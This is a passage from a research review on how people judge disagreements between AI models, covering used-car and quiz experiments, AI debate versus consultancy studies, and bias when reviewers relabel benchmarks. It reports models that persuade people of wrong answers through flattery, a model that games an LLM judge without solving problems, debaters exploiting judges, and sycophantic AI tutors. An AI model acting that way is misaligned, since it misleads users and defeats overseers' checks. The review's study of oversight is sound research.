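Some participants also saw written explanations of the AI's assessments. People accepted correct recommendations 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them, and were about as likely to override wrong ones either way. The best-performing group, which saw both the explanations and the partial assessments, was right on 66.9% of the cars, compared with the 75% they would have gotten right by accepting every recommendation.

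Both partial assessments came from separate requests to GPT-5.1, so if it misunderstood the German car market, both could be wrong for the same reason. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may have treated them as two independent confirmations, but could not test this. Models from different companies also make correlated errors, so panels of them have a milder form of the same problem.

### Why disagreement mattered in some experiments and not in others

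Lu and colleagues found that visible disagreement made people follow an AI less, while Mishra and colleagues found that it had no effect. Tsuchiya and Baba's comparison of split and unanimous panels seems to support the first finding, but Mishra and colleagues' data would also show a large effect if analysed that way. In their study, people who could see the partial assessments followed the overall recommendation on about 79% of the cars when the assessments agreed and 65% when they disagreed, compared with 69% and 65% for people who couldn't see them. Nearly all the effect of seeing the assessments therefore came from agreement, which made people follow the AI more.

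Tsuchiya and Baba had no group that saw the majority's verdict without seeing how the panel had split, so their results can't show whether a dissenter made people more independent or unanimity made them less independent.

This doesn't explain the results of Lu and colleagues or of Reingold and colleagues, who compared people who saw a dissenting opinion with people who saw only one AI's prediction. A better explanation may be the balance of opinions on the screen. In those two experiments, a dissenting opinion turned one vote for the AI's recommendation into a tie. In the used-car experiment, revealing a disagreement added one assessment that supported the overall recommendation and one that opposed it. For someone who counted votes, the tally would go from 1–0 to 2–1, which gives her little reason to change her mind. When the assessments agreed, it would go from 1–0 to 3–0.

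No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and one result doesn't fit it. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people did not follow the AI more when the second opinion agreed with it. They may have become warier of the AI in general after seeing other people contradict it on other reviews.

Differences in the task could also matter. Lu and colleagues' participants rushed. Mishra and colleagues kept each car on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and their median participant took 17 minutes. People who had looked at the car themselves may have had less need to see the models disagree. Even when the dispute was hidden, Mishra and colleagues' participants overrode wrong recommendations somewhat more often on the disputed cars, so some of those cars may have looked suspicious anyway. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because Reingold and colleagues' participants spent about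 15 minutes on 20 short reviews and still responded to dissent.

It seems to matter little whether people think the second opinion comes from a person or a machine, since changing that label had no significant effect in Lu and colleagues' second experiment. It may matter more whether the opinion comes from a separate adviser. Both labels in that experiment described a separate adviser, while the used-car assessments were parts of one system. Reingold and colleagues' comparison also suggests this, because evidence against a prediction had more effect when it came from a second model.

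Mishra and colleagues suggest that people ignored the disagreement because the screen included no explanation of what it meant. That may be true, but the screens in the other two experiments didn't include one either, so the missing explanation can't account for the difference in results.

If the balance of opinions is what matters, a product's design could determine whether users act on a disagreement. Microsoft's Model Council leaves the user to break a tie. Perplexity's proposes an answer, as the used-car display did, so its users may see the disagreement and still accept that answer.

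Responding to a disagreement improves people's rulings only if they can work out which answer is wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite one experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in particular. Readers can use such an inconsistency to find where the reasoning fails, but they can't do that when they see only that one model answered "reasonable" and another "overpriced".

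### Quiz players choosing between two agents

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who could often tell which answer was wrong. The researchers ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each team chose two agents. For the questions studied here, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each agent's answer, with its stated confidence and a short explanation, and gave a final answer that counted for points.

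| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than they could have by always trusting the better agent, which would have scored at most 77.6%. They did so partly by using their own knowledge and occasionally by finding a right answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first. People in the other experiments in this section rarely did better than they would have by following a single adviser.

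A quiz question contains several clues, so a player who can't think of the answer may still recognize it and check it against them. That probably explains how teams whose first answers were right less than half the time could choose so well between other people's suggestions. The questions also favoured teamwork because the authors wrote them to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI. Players would have less to add to current models' answers on questions like these.

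Teams were more willing to change their answers when the agents agreed. They switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer, but 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right. When a team's first answer was wrong and correct help was available, the team failed to use it in 0.7% of cases when the agents agreed and 6.2% when they disagreed.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons players gave for their team's decisions. The table covers 682 cases in which a team reconsidered its answer with at least one correct answer in front of it. I calculated the number of cases from the published percentages.

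| What the team went by | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents gave the same answer | 375 | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The 100% in the first row means only that the team never gave up a right answer for a wrong one that both agents shared. The table leaves out cases in which the team and both agents were all wrong, so the figure doesn't show that the agents were always right when they agreed.

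In the other 307 cases, teams reached the right answer about 85% of the time. They relied mostly on their own knowledge, which a non-specialist would not have. Choosing the agent that sounded more confident worked little better than chance, although 11 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

Stated confidence is hard to compare between agents because different people built them and their scores share no common scale. When two agents were asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. An agent's scores may still be useful for comparing its own answers, since an agent that usually reports 95% may be less reliable when it reports 70%.

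Explanations also influenced the players, who tended to choose those that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Neither feature was a good sign that the answer was correct. Of the leading features, only pointing to specific evidence in the question predicted both which explanation players would choose and whether its answer was right.

### When one model backs the reviewer's own answer

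The quiz teams did worst when they had started with a wrong answer and one agent repeated it while the other gave the right one. They failed to take the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 2.0% when neither agent repeated their mistake. The figures here come from the preprint of Gor and colleagues' paper. The conference version gives 60.7% instead of 64.5%, and several of its other figures also differ slightly.

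Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and the result is what would be expected from that bias when two models disagree. But it rests on only 31 cases. In 604 other cases, where the team's first answer was right and at least one agent agreed with it, the team almost always kept its answer. Keeping an answer that an agent shares was therefore usually a good rule. It fails when the person and one model make the same mistake, which leaves the other model's correct answer in the minority.

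The opposite error was less common. When a team's first answer was right but neither agent agreed with it, the team switched to a wrong one in 12.9% of 62 cases. These players resisted wrong advice far better than Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, probably because they had better reasons for their first answers.

### Learning which adviser to trust

Quiz teams could also see how often each agent was right, which a person comparing chatbots usually can't. At the start, the teams knew nothing about the agents, not even their underlying models. Over the tournament, the agents they picked first tended to be the ones that scored best. For the questions described above, the correlation between the order of picks and the agents' scores was 0.74 in the in-person tournament and 0.43 in the online one, where it was not statistically significant. Each tournament had only eight agents.

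Teams also got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, raising their success rate from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The gains were clearest on the hardest questions. Practice may not explain all the improvement, because each round had a different theme and some themes suited the players or the agents better. Mishra and colleagues' participants, by contrast, never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not discover that agreement between the two assessments meant nothing.

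## Does hearing the models argue improve the ruling?

A reviewer who sees two conflicting answers may not be able to find the mistake in either on her own. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers, and each looks for mistakes in the other's argument. People who read debates have mostly ruled more accurately than people who heard a single advocate, mainly because they gave up fewer right answers. But most of these experiments guaranteed that one side was right, and they made the single advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, which real models seldom do.

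### Why an opponent might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An advocate for a false answer has to keep it consistent with everything the opponent raises, while the opponent needs to find only one step that the reviewer can recognize as false.

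Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one, as in their example of counting prime numbers. Suppose model A claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Model B disputes this, so A must say how many primes are in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 169, at least one is wrong. B picks a wrong one, A splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After at most ten splits they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, which A counts as prime and B points out is 7 × 13. The reviewer never has to count the primes. If A's total had been right, B would have had no wrong count to pick.

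In complexity theory, a reviewer limited to fast checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by judging debates in which the models argue perfectly. If she checked one model's answer directly, she could settle only problems in NP, which researchers believe is a smaller class.

Real reviewers and debaters fall short of this ideal. Irving and colleagues worried that someone who already believes a false statement might keep believing it whatever the opposing debater says. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified mathematical model of debate in which a debater can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall when losing.

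### An exchange about Concorde

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research into such flights, then dropped the idea as unviable. The researchers counted the first as true.

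The first debater wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973 because of sonic booms. The second argued that research had failed to produce a reliable supersonic airliner and added that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

In this exchange, the second debater's case depends on the claim that no supersonic airliner existed, and the first debater has named Concorde. A reviewer who remembers Concorde can reject that case without knowing anything about aviation policy.

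The second debater might reasonably have won with two arguments it missed. By the first debater's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde entered service, so it is unclear what "existing market" the ban constrained. The American government also did fund a supersonic airliner, until Congress cut the funding in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have subject experts check them, so a few of the rulings they marked wrong may have been defensible.

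### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the reviewer can ask questions. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a reviewer who always agrees scores 50%. A person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is also in a consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), although a good chatbot is right far more than half the time.

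*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison between debate and consultancy. The advocates were people, including 12 members of a university debate team, who argued about short stories that the reviewer had not read. Reviewers were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 46% of the mistaken rulings after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistaken rulings after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate was no better than consultancy.

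*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference between debate and consultancy when AI models did the arguing. On similar questions, people were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help.

In both experiments, the advocates could read a story that the reviewer couldn't, and the software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Debate therefore gave reviewers reliable evidence as well as arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that without such hidden information, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak LLM judge the question directly. When Recchia and colleagues gave people a written argument for each option, with no rebuttals, their overall accuracy did not significantly improve either.

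### People gained from debate, but most AI judges did not

Carro and colleagues published their experiment in October 2026. They used no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Reviewers chose a statement, read three rounds of argument or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and chose again. They could not look anything up. The five human experiments had 507 participants in all, and these three had one reviewer per ruling:

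| What the reviewer saw | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% → 73% |
| Debate on the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% → 68% |
| Debate on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% → 57% |

Only the second group's accuracy changed significantly (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the group's confidence rose more than in either debate group.

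The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it left them with good judgement. The debate group scored 57.6%, which 92 people could easily have scored by tossing coins. It also had more room to improve than the consultancy group, because it started ten points lower. About half of the people who read a debate began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of their answers were still wrong.

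The third group tested whether the benefit carries over to other questions. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit does transfer, because this group's final score of 58.4% was almost the same as the second group's. But the uncertainty on the difference between the two scores runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have transferred fully or not at all. The third group's score was also not significantly better than chance. A clearer test would need about 300 people to reliably detect an eight-point advantage over chance, plus a comparison group that answered the second question without reading a debate.

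Reading the same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of LLM judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could add little and could lead them to abandon right answers. The small ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

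The researchers also instructed some LLM judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. This may reflect instruction-following more than resistance to the arguments, since the model was told to answer from the assigned viewpoint, though also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. With the same kind of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by about ten points overall.

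Before any debate, LLM judges without assigned beliefs were right about 80% of the time on average. A person who had asked one of them would probably have done much better than the people who read a debate.

### Reviewers with strong beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These reviewers judged whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block viruses compared with surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and reviewers could question it. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

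| Reviewers | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for mainstream reviewers because they compare final scores after debate with final scores after consultancy. That difference was 15.2 points for mainstream reviewers and a non-significant 4.7 for sceptics. It was larger for mainstream reviewers because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When a consultant argued against a reviewer's correct answer, mainstream reviewers kept the answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. People who distrust official advice may also be warier of a single adviser.

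The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge debates. It was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. However, the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, an advantage they didn't have with people. The fairer comparison is 77.3%, GPT-4o's accuracy when the debaters did not know its persona.

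It isn't clear why a persona should help. It didn't make GPT-4o rule more like the people it imitated. After debates, the model agreed with them 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Carro and colleagues' LLM judges with assigned beliefs did not show the same advantage and were about as accurate as people.

### Debate protects right answers

Debate helped in nearly the same way in both experiments. The published figures give the share of wrong first answers that people corrected and the share of right first answers that they abandoned.

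| Experiment | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| October 2026, debate on the same question | 35% | 11% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |

Reviewers corrected no more of their mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy, but after a debate they were much less likely to abandon a correct answer, probably because one debater always defended it. In a consultancy, a reviewer with the right answer often heard only from an advocate for the wrong one.

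That advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, reviewers were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would score 70%, the same as after debate and the same as if they accepted everything the consultant said. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 79%, compared with 90% if they accepted everything.

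On disputed items, though, even the better model is often wrong. In the earlier example of two models with 80% and 70% accuracy, a reviewer had to be right on more than 63% of disputes to improve on the better model, or more than 71% if the models' errors were correlated. People scored 58% after debates in the October 2026 experiment, 70% in the COVID-19 study and 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment with verified quotations. The comparison is rough because none of these questions came from natural disputes between models, but it suggests that debate is most likely to be worthwhile when the reviewer can check what the debaters cite.

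### Can persuasive skill outrun the truth?

People don't reliably find true arguments more convincing than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. When they never learned the correct answers, an LLM that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38%. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. True claims had an advantage only with people who were already very confident. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with persuasion.

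These conversations were consultancies, and supporters of debate would reply that this is why a reviewer needs to hear from an opposing model. Khan and colleagues tested this by having models generate several arguments and keep the most persuasive. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the right answer gained more. The judge in these tests was usually an LLM, and it could see which quotations were genuine. Without that check, a debater might gain more from inventing facts.

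Persuasion could become a bigger problem if developers train models to win debates. Early results are mixed. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained to please an LLM judge on mathematics problems learned to earn high marks without solving them. Training two models to debate reduced this behavior. Carro and colleagues cite another project in which debate training raised accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

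### When a model believes its wrong answer

In the experiments with human judges and AI debaters, the researchers assigned the sides. The model defending the false answer often had good evidence that it was false, which may have weakened its case. In a real disagreement between chatbots, each argues for the answer it gave on its own.

The wrong side could be harder to beat when the model defending it believes it is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had them debate. The models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured. Yet when GPT-5 compared the same model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it rated the arguments against as better, especially for clarity and relevance.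 An LLM also judged the debates, and the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much a sincere mistake would mislead a person.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested something closer to a natural dispute. One model solved a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker LLM then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by helping the judge recognize wrong solutions, so debate can help a judge catch the errors of a model that is sincerely mistaken.

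Hearing the models argue helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two combinations of critic and judge, judges checked the solution less often once they had a critic, and tended to repeat the criticism instead of testing it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, not from later rebuttals. The judges were all models, but a human reviewer could also make the mistake of accepting an objection without checking it.

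### When neither answer is right

Most debate experiments exclude by design the case in which both models are wrong. The original proposal allowed for it because Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be free to choose their answers, agree with each other or argue that a question was too hard to settle. Elasky and colleagues' judge could also reject a solution that the critic had wrongly endorsed.

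Argument can still help if the reviewer is free to give her own answer. Suppose one of the Leeds worker's chatbots uses the old three-month limit, and the other uses the new six-month limit but counts from the end of her internal appeal. In a good debate, the second would point out that the law changed on 1 October, and the first that an appeal doesn't delay the start of the time limit. She could combine the two corrections to get 11 April, a date neither had proposed. If both chatbots had used the old limit and disagreed only about the appeal, neither would have had a reason to mention the new law.

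## Can labels settled by human reviewers be trusted to score AI models?

When a reviewer settles a dispute about a benchmark item, the ruling becomes the reference label, and developers score later models against it. This relabelling can make the labels more accurate and still give a misleading score. If reviewers check only the items where a model contradicts the label, that model can gain points but never lose any. If they read the model's reasons before ruling, the model may gain points it doesn't deserve.

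### Two reviewers and 141 disputed summaries

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two datasets of news articles with machine-written summaries. Each summary is labeled either as consistent with the article or as containing a hallucination, meaning something the article doesn't support. Three experts had judged every summary. In the larger dataset, SummEval, a summary counted as consistent only if all three gave it full marks for consistency. In the smaller one, QAGS-C, each sentence needed approval from at least two of the three.

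GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the summaries. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported passage it found, or wrote "none". A summary was disputed if the two models and the old label did not all agree. In QAGS-C, 41 of the 235 summaries were disputed, and people reviewed all of them. In SummEval, 242 of the 1,600 were disputed, and people reviewed 100 of those.

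The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, an AI engineer and a research assistant, who apparently had no experience with hallucination research or with the subjects of the articles. They saw the article, the summary, the old label, and both models' reasons and quoted passages. They first ruled separately, each using a personal definition of hallucination. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

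| Who disagreed with the other two | QAGS-C: reviewers sided with the dissenting model or models | SummEval: the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Both models, against the label | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2% when they were scored against the new QAGS-C labels. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that one round of annotation may not be enough for a task this ambiguous, and that models can catch subtle errors that human annotators miss.

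### Bad labels or swayed reviewers?

Atasoy and colleagues may well be right about the labels. The articles average more than 350 words, and an annotator can easily miss one wrong detail in a summary. Once a model has quoted the detail, a reviewer can search the article for it, a kind of checking that non-specialists do well. They also cite Nahum and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs can detect likely label errors and that human re-annotation can change models' scores substantially. Li and colleagues' reviewer, who saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts, disagreed with most of the HaluEval labels that both judges had contradicted.

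But the models' reasons may also have persuaded the reviewers to overturn correct labels. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasons and quoted passages can influence the decision. Their results can't show how often this happened, because nobody ruled on the same summaries without seeing the reasons and passages.

The counts fit both explanations. In 101 of the 141 disputes, at least one model had quoted a suspect passage, and the reviewers ruled that the summary contained a hallucination in 94 of them (93%). In the other 40, only the old label indicated a hallucination, and the reviewers agreed with it in 13 (33%). The reviewers could look up any passage a model had quoted, but the old label came without a quotation or a reason, so they had to work out for themselves what the experts had objected to. Even an unbiased reviewer would miss some real errors under those conditions.

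Some of the changes may also reflect a different standard. In SummEval, all three experts had given full marks to 34 of the reviewed summaries in which both models found a hallucination, and the reviewers sided with the models on all 34. The experts may have missed these errors, or the reviewers may have counted small additions that the experts considered harmless. A stricter standard can be reasonable, but applying it doesn't show that the old labels were mistakes, and it favours models that are equally strict. Gemini flagged more summaries than GPT-5 Mini did, and its lead on QAGS-C grew from 1.7 points to 6.0 after the review.

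A blind comparison would separate these explanations better. A second pair of reviewers could rule on the same summaries after seeing only the article, the summary and a written definition of hallucination. If they also rejected most of the old labels, the problem would more likely be the labels.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a similar comparison on a more subjective task. They hired 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations, such as people's reasons for getting a COVID-19 vaccine. Some workers saw themes suggested by an LLM, and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

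In the main set of 200 quotations, the unassisted groups chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's answers, also unchanged, scored 0.44 and 0.79.

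The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Unassisted people found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the quotations, and people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

These figures show that people can review every label and still move the answer key a long way towards the model that is later scored against it. They don't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and the suggestions may have included some that people had missed. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers had a more factual task and saw conflicting verdicts instead of one set of suggestions, so the effect on them was probably smaller.

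### The tie-break and the unread summaries

When the two reviewers disagreed, they discussed the item. If they still disagreed, a majority of five votes decided the label, with one vote each for the two reviewers, the two models and the old label. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so when both models disagreed with the old label, their answer became the new one. A model's own answer could therefore help decide whether that answer was counted as correct.

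This rule is hard to defend, but it can't explain most of the result. The reviewers had agreed from the start on 36 of the 41 items in QAGS-C and 83 of the 100 in SummEval, so a vote could have decided at most 22 rulings. Even if a vote had decided all 22 in favor of the models and against the label, the reviewers would still have agreed with both models, without a vote, on 48 of the 84 items where both models disagreed with the label.

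A more serious problem with the SummEval scores is that Atasoy and colleagues reviewed only the first 100 of the 242 disputes and assumed the other 142 would have had similar results. A random sample of 100 would have been safer, since neighbouring items may come from the same article or summarization system.

The published results also contradict each other. Both models reportedly agree with the new label on about 92.4% of summaries, so each model's accuracy should be at least that high, but the published accuracies are 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 90.7% for Gemini. Applying the counts from the reviewed items to all 242 disputes would put GPT-5 Mini at about 95% and Gemini at about 97%. GPT-5 Mini's published gain of 2.3 points is close to what the 100 reviewed items would produce on their own. The QAGS-C figures, which needed no extrapolation, are consistent.

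### How reviewing only disputes inflates a score

Even a perfect reviewer would not remove the bias. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items, 90% of its labels are right, and a model is right on 85% of the items, with its errors independent of the label errors. The model and the labels disagree on 220 items, and the model is right on 85 of those.

One reviewer rules correctly on all 220 disputes. Another sides with the model in 90% of those where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. The table shows how many answers count in the model's favour.

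| What happened | Items | Before review | After perfect review | After the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and label both right | 765 | 765 | 765 | 765 |
| Model right, label wrong | 85 | 0 | 85 | 76.5 |
| Model wrong, label right | 135 | 0 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Model and label both wrong | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Model's score | | 78.0% | 86.5% | 89.7% |

The model's true accuracy is 85%. The old labels understate it by seven points, and the perfect reviewer overstates it by 1.5 points, because she never sees the 15 items where the label matches the model's wrong answer. The second reviewer overstates it by 4.7 points, mostly because she accepts some of the model's wrong answers.

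Every disputed item counts as an error by the model before the review, so no ruling can lower its score. The bias also grows if the model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same items, as they may when an earlier model helped write the labels. With 50 shared errors instead of 15, this model would score 90% after review by a perfect reviewer.

The second reviewer raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 93.6%, but the remaining errors favour the model whose disagreements with the labels she reviewed. If a developer used her labels to test a new model that is also right on 85% of items, with errors independent of the first model's and of the old labels', the new model would score 80.5%. It would be nine points below the first model only because nobody reviewed the items on which it disagreed with the labels. With the perfect reviewer's labels, the gap would be about 2.5 points.

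Atasoy and colleagues reduced this unfairness by using two models to find disputes, so each could lose points when the reviewers sided with the other. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini gained 16 items and lost the six on which the reviewers sided only with Gemini. Neither model could lose points on the 194 summaries where both agreed with the old label. Any other model tested on the new labels would be at a disadvantage.

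### The same argument in medical testing

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. A laboratory runs a new test and an established one on every specimen, then runs a third test only on specimens where the first two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the method usually overestimates a test's performance. The size of the bias depends partly on how accurate the new test is.

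The method is used for much the same reason that benchmarks are relabelled. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes a new test that detects infections the established test misses. Each of those detections counts as a false alarm unless somebody checks it, just as a strong model loses points when its answer is right and the label is wrong.

Hadgu (2001) rejected the method altogether in *Discrepant analysis*. Using a typical published example, he showed that it could exaggerate a test's accuracy enough to matter clinically. He also objected in principle to letting a new test play any part in deciding who has the disease, because in discrepant analysis the new test's results determine which patients are checked again. Hadgu was replying to researchers who claimed that the method was usually less biased than relying on the established test, at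 least for specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears.

The invented benchmark gives both sides some support. Both reviewers brought the model's score closer to its true value of 85% than the old labels had. But the reviewed labels overstated the score, whereas the old ones had understated it, and overstating is more dangerous when a developer is deciding whether a system is ready to use.

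The FDA's guidance for manufacturers of medical tests, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, devotes an appendix to an example of the practice and the problems it causes.

Researchers still differ in how they report these checks. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes follow-up testing of 62 results on which a new test and a comparison test disagreed. In one case, the comparison test detected a bacterium and the new test did not. When another test also found nothing, the researchers changed the new test's result from a false negative to a true negative. Such changes raised the new test's reported agreement with positive results to 95.3%, although 34 of the 62 disagreements remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is more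 careful. It reports what the researchers found when they investigated disagreements, but leaves the original performance figures unchanged.

A benchmark developer could do the same by publishing the score against the old labels next to the score against the reviewed ones. The need is greater with AI models because human reviewers can read a model's explanation before ruling, as Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers did, while the result of a third laboratory test doesn't depend on an explanation from the first.

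### Checking the items on which everyone agrees

A reviewer has to read some undisputed items to find errors that disputes don't reveal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) did this in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, a study of AI tutors. They tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stop correcting a student's misconception when the student pressed them to agree, for instance by saying "my notes say I'm right". The same two models then judged each of 4,529 tutor responses as a pass or as sycophancy, meaning the tutor had given in.

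The judges disagreed on 530 responses. The authors reviewed all of them and ruled that 520 were sycophantic. They also reviewed a random sample of 100 responses on which the judges agreed. Of these, 98 were usable, and both judges had labeled all 98 not sycophantic. The authors changed 10 of those labels to sycophantic.

The second check, a review of 98 responses that both judges had passed, was much more productive. It found 10 errors with less than a fifth of the reading that the 530 splits required. The published totals imply that the Claude judge alone had objected in about 522 of those splits and the GPT judge alone in about eight. A simple rule that counted a response as sycophantic if either judge said so would have matched the authors' rulings on all but 10 splits, so the human review improved on the rule in only those 10 cases. Nobody could have known beforehand that the rule would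 work so well, but a pilot review of 50 splits would have suggested it.

Kasneci and Kasneci report an overall sycophancy rate of 14.1%, which includes the 10 corrections but is not adjusted for similar errors among the roughly 3,800 agreed passes that nobody read. If about 10% of those were also sycophantic, they would add nearly 400 cases and raise the rate to about 23%. With only 98 responses checked, the plausible range for the rate is roughly 19% to 29%. Even so, this sample changes the estimate far more than the rulings on the 530 splits did.

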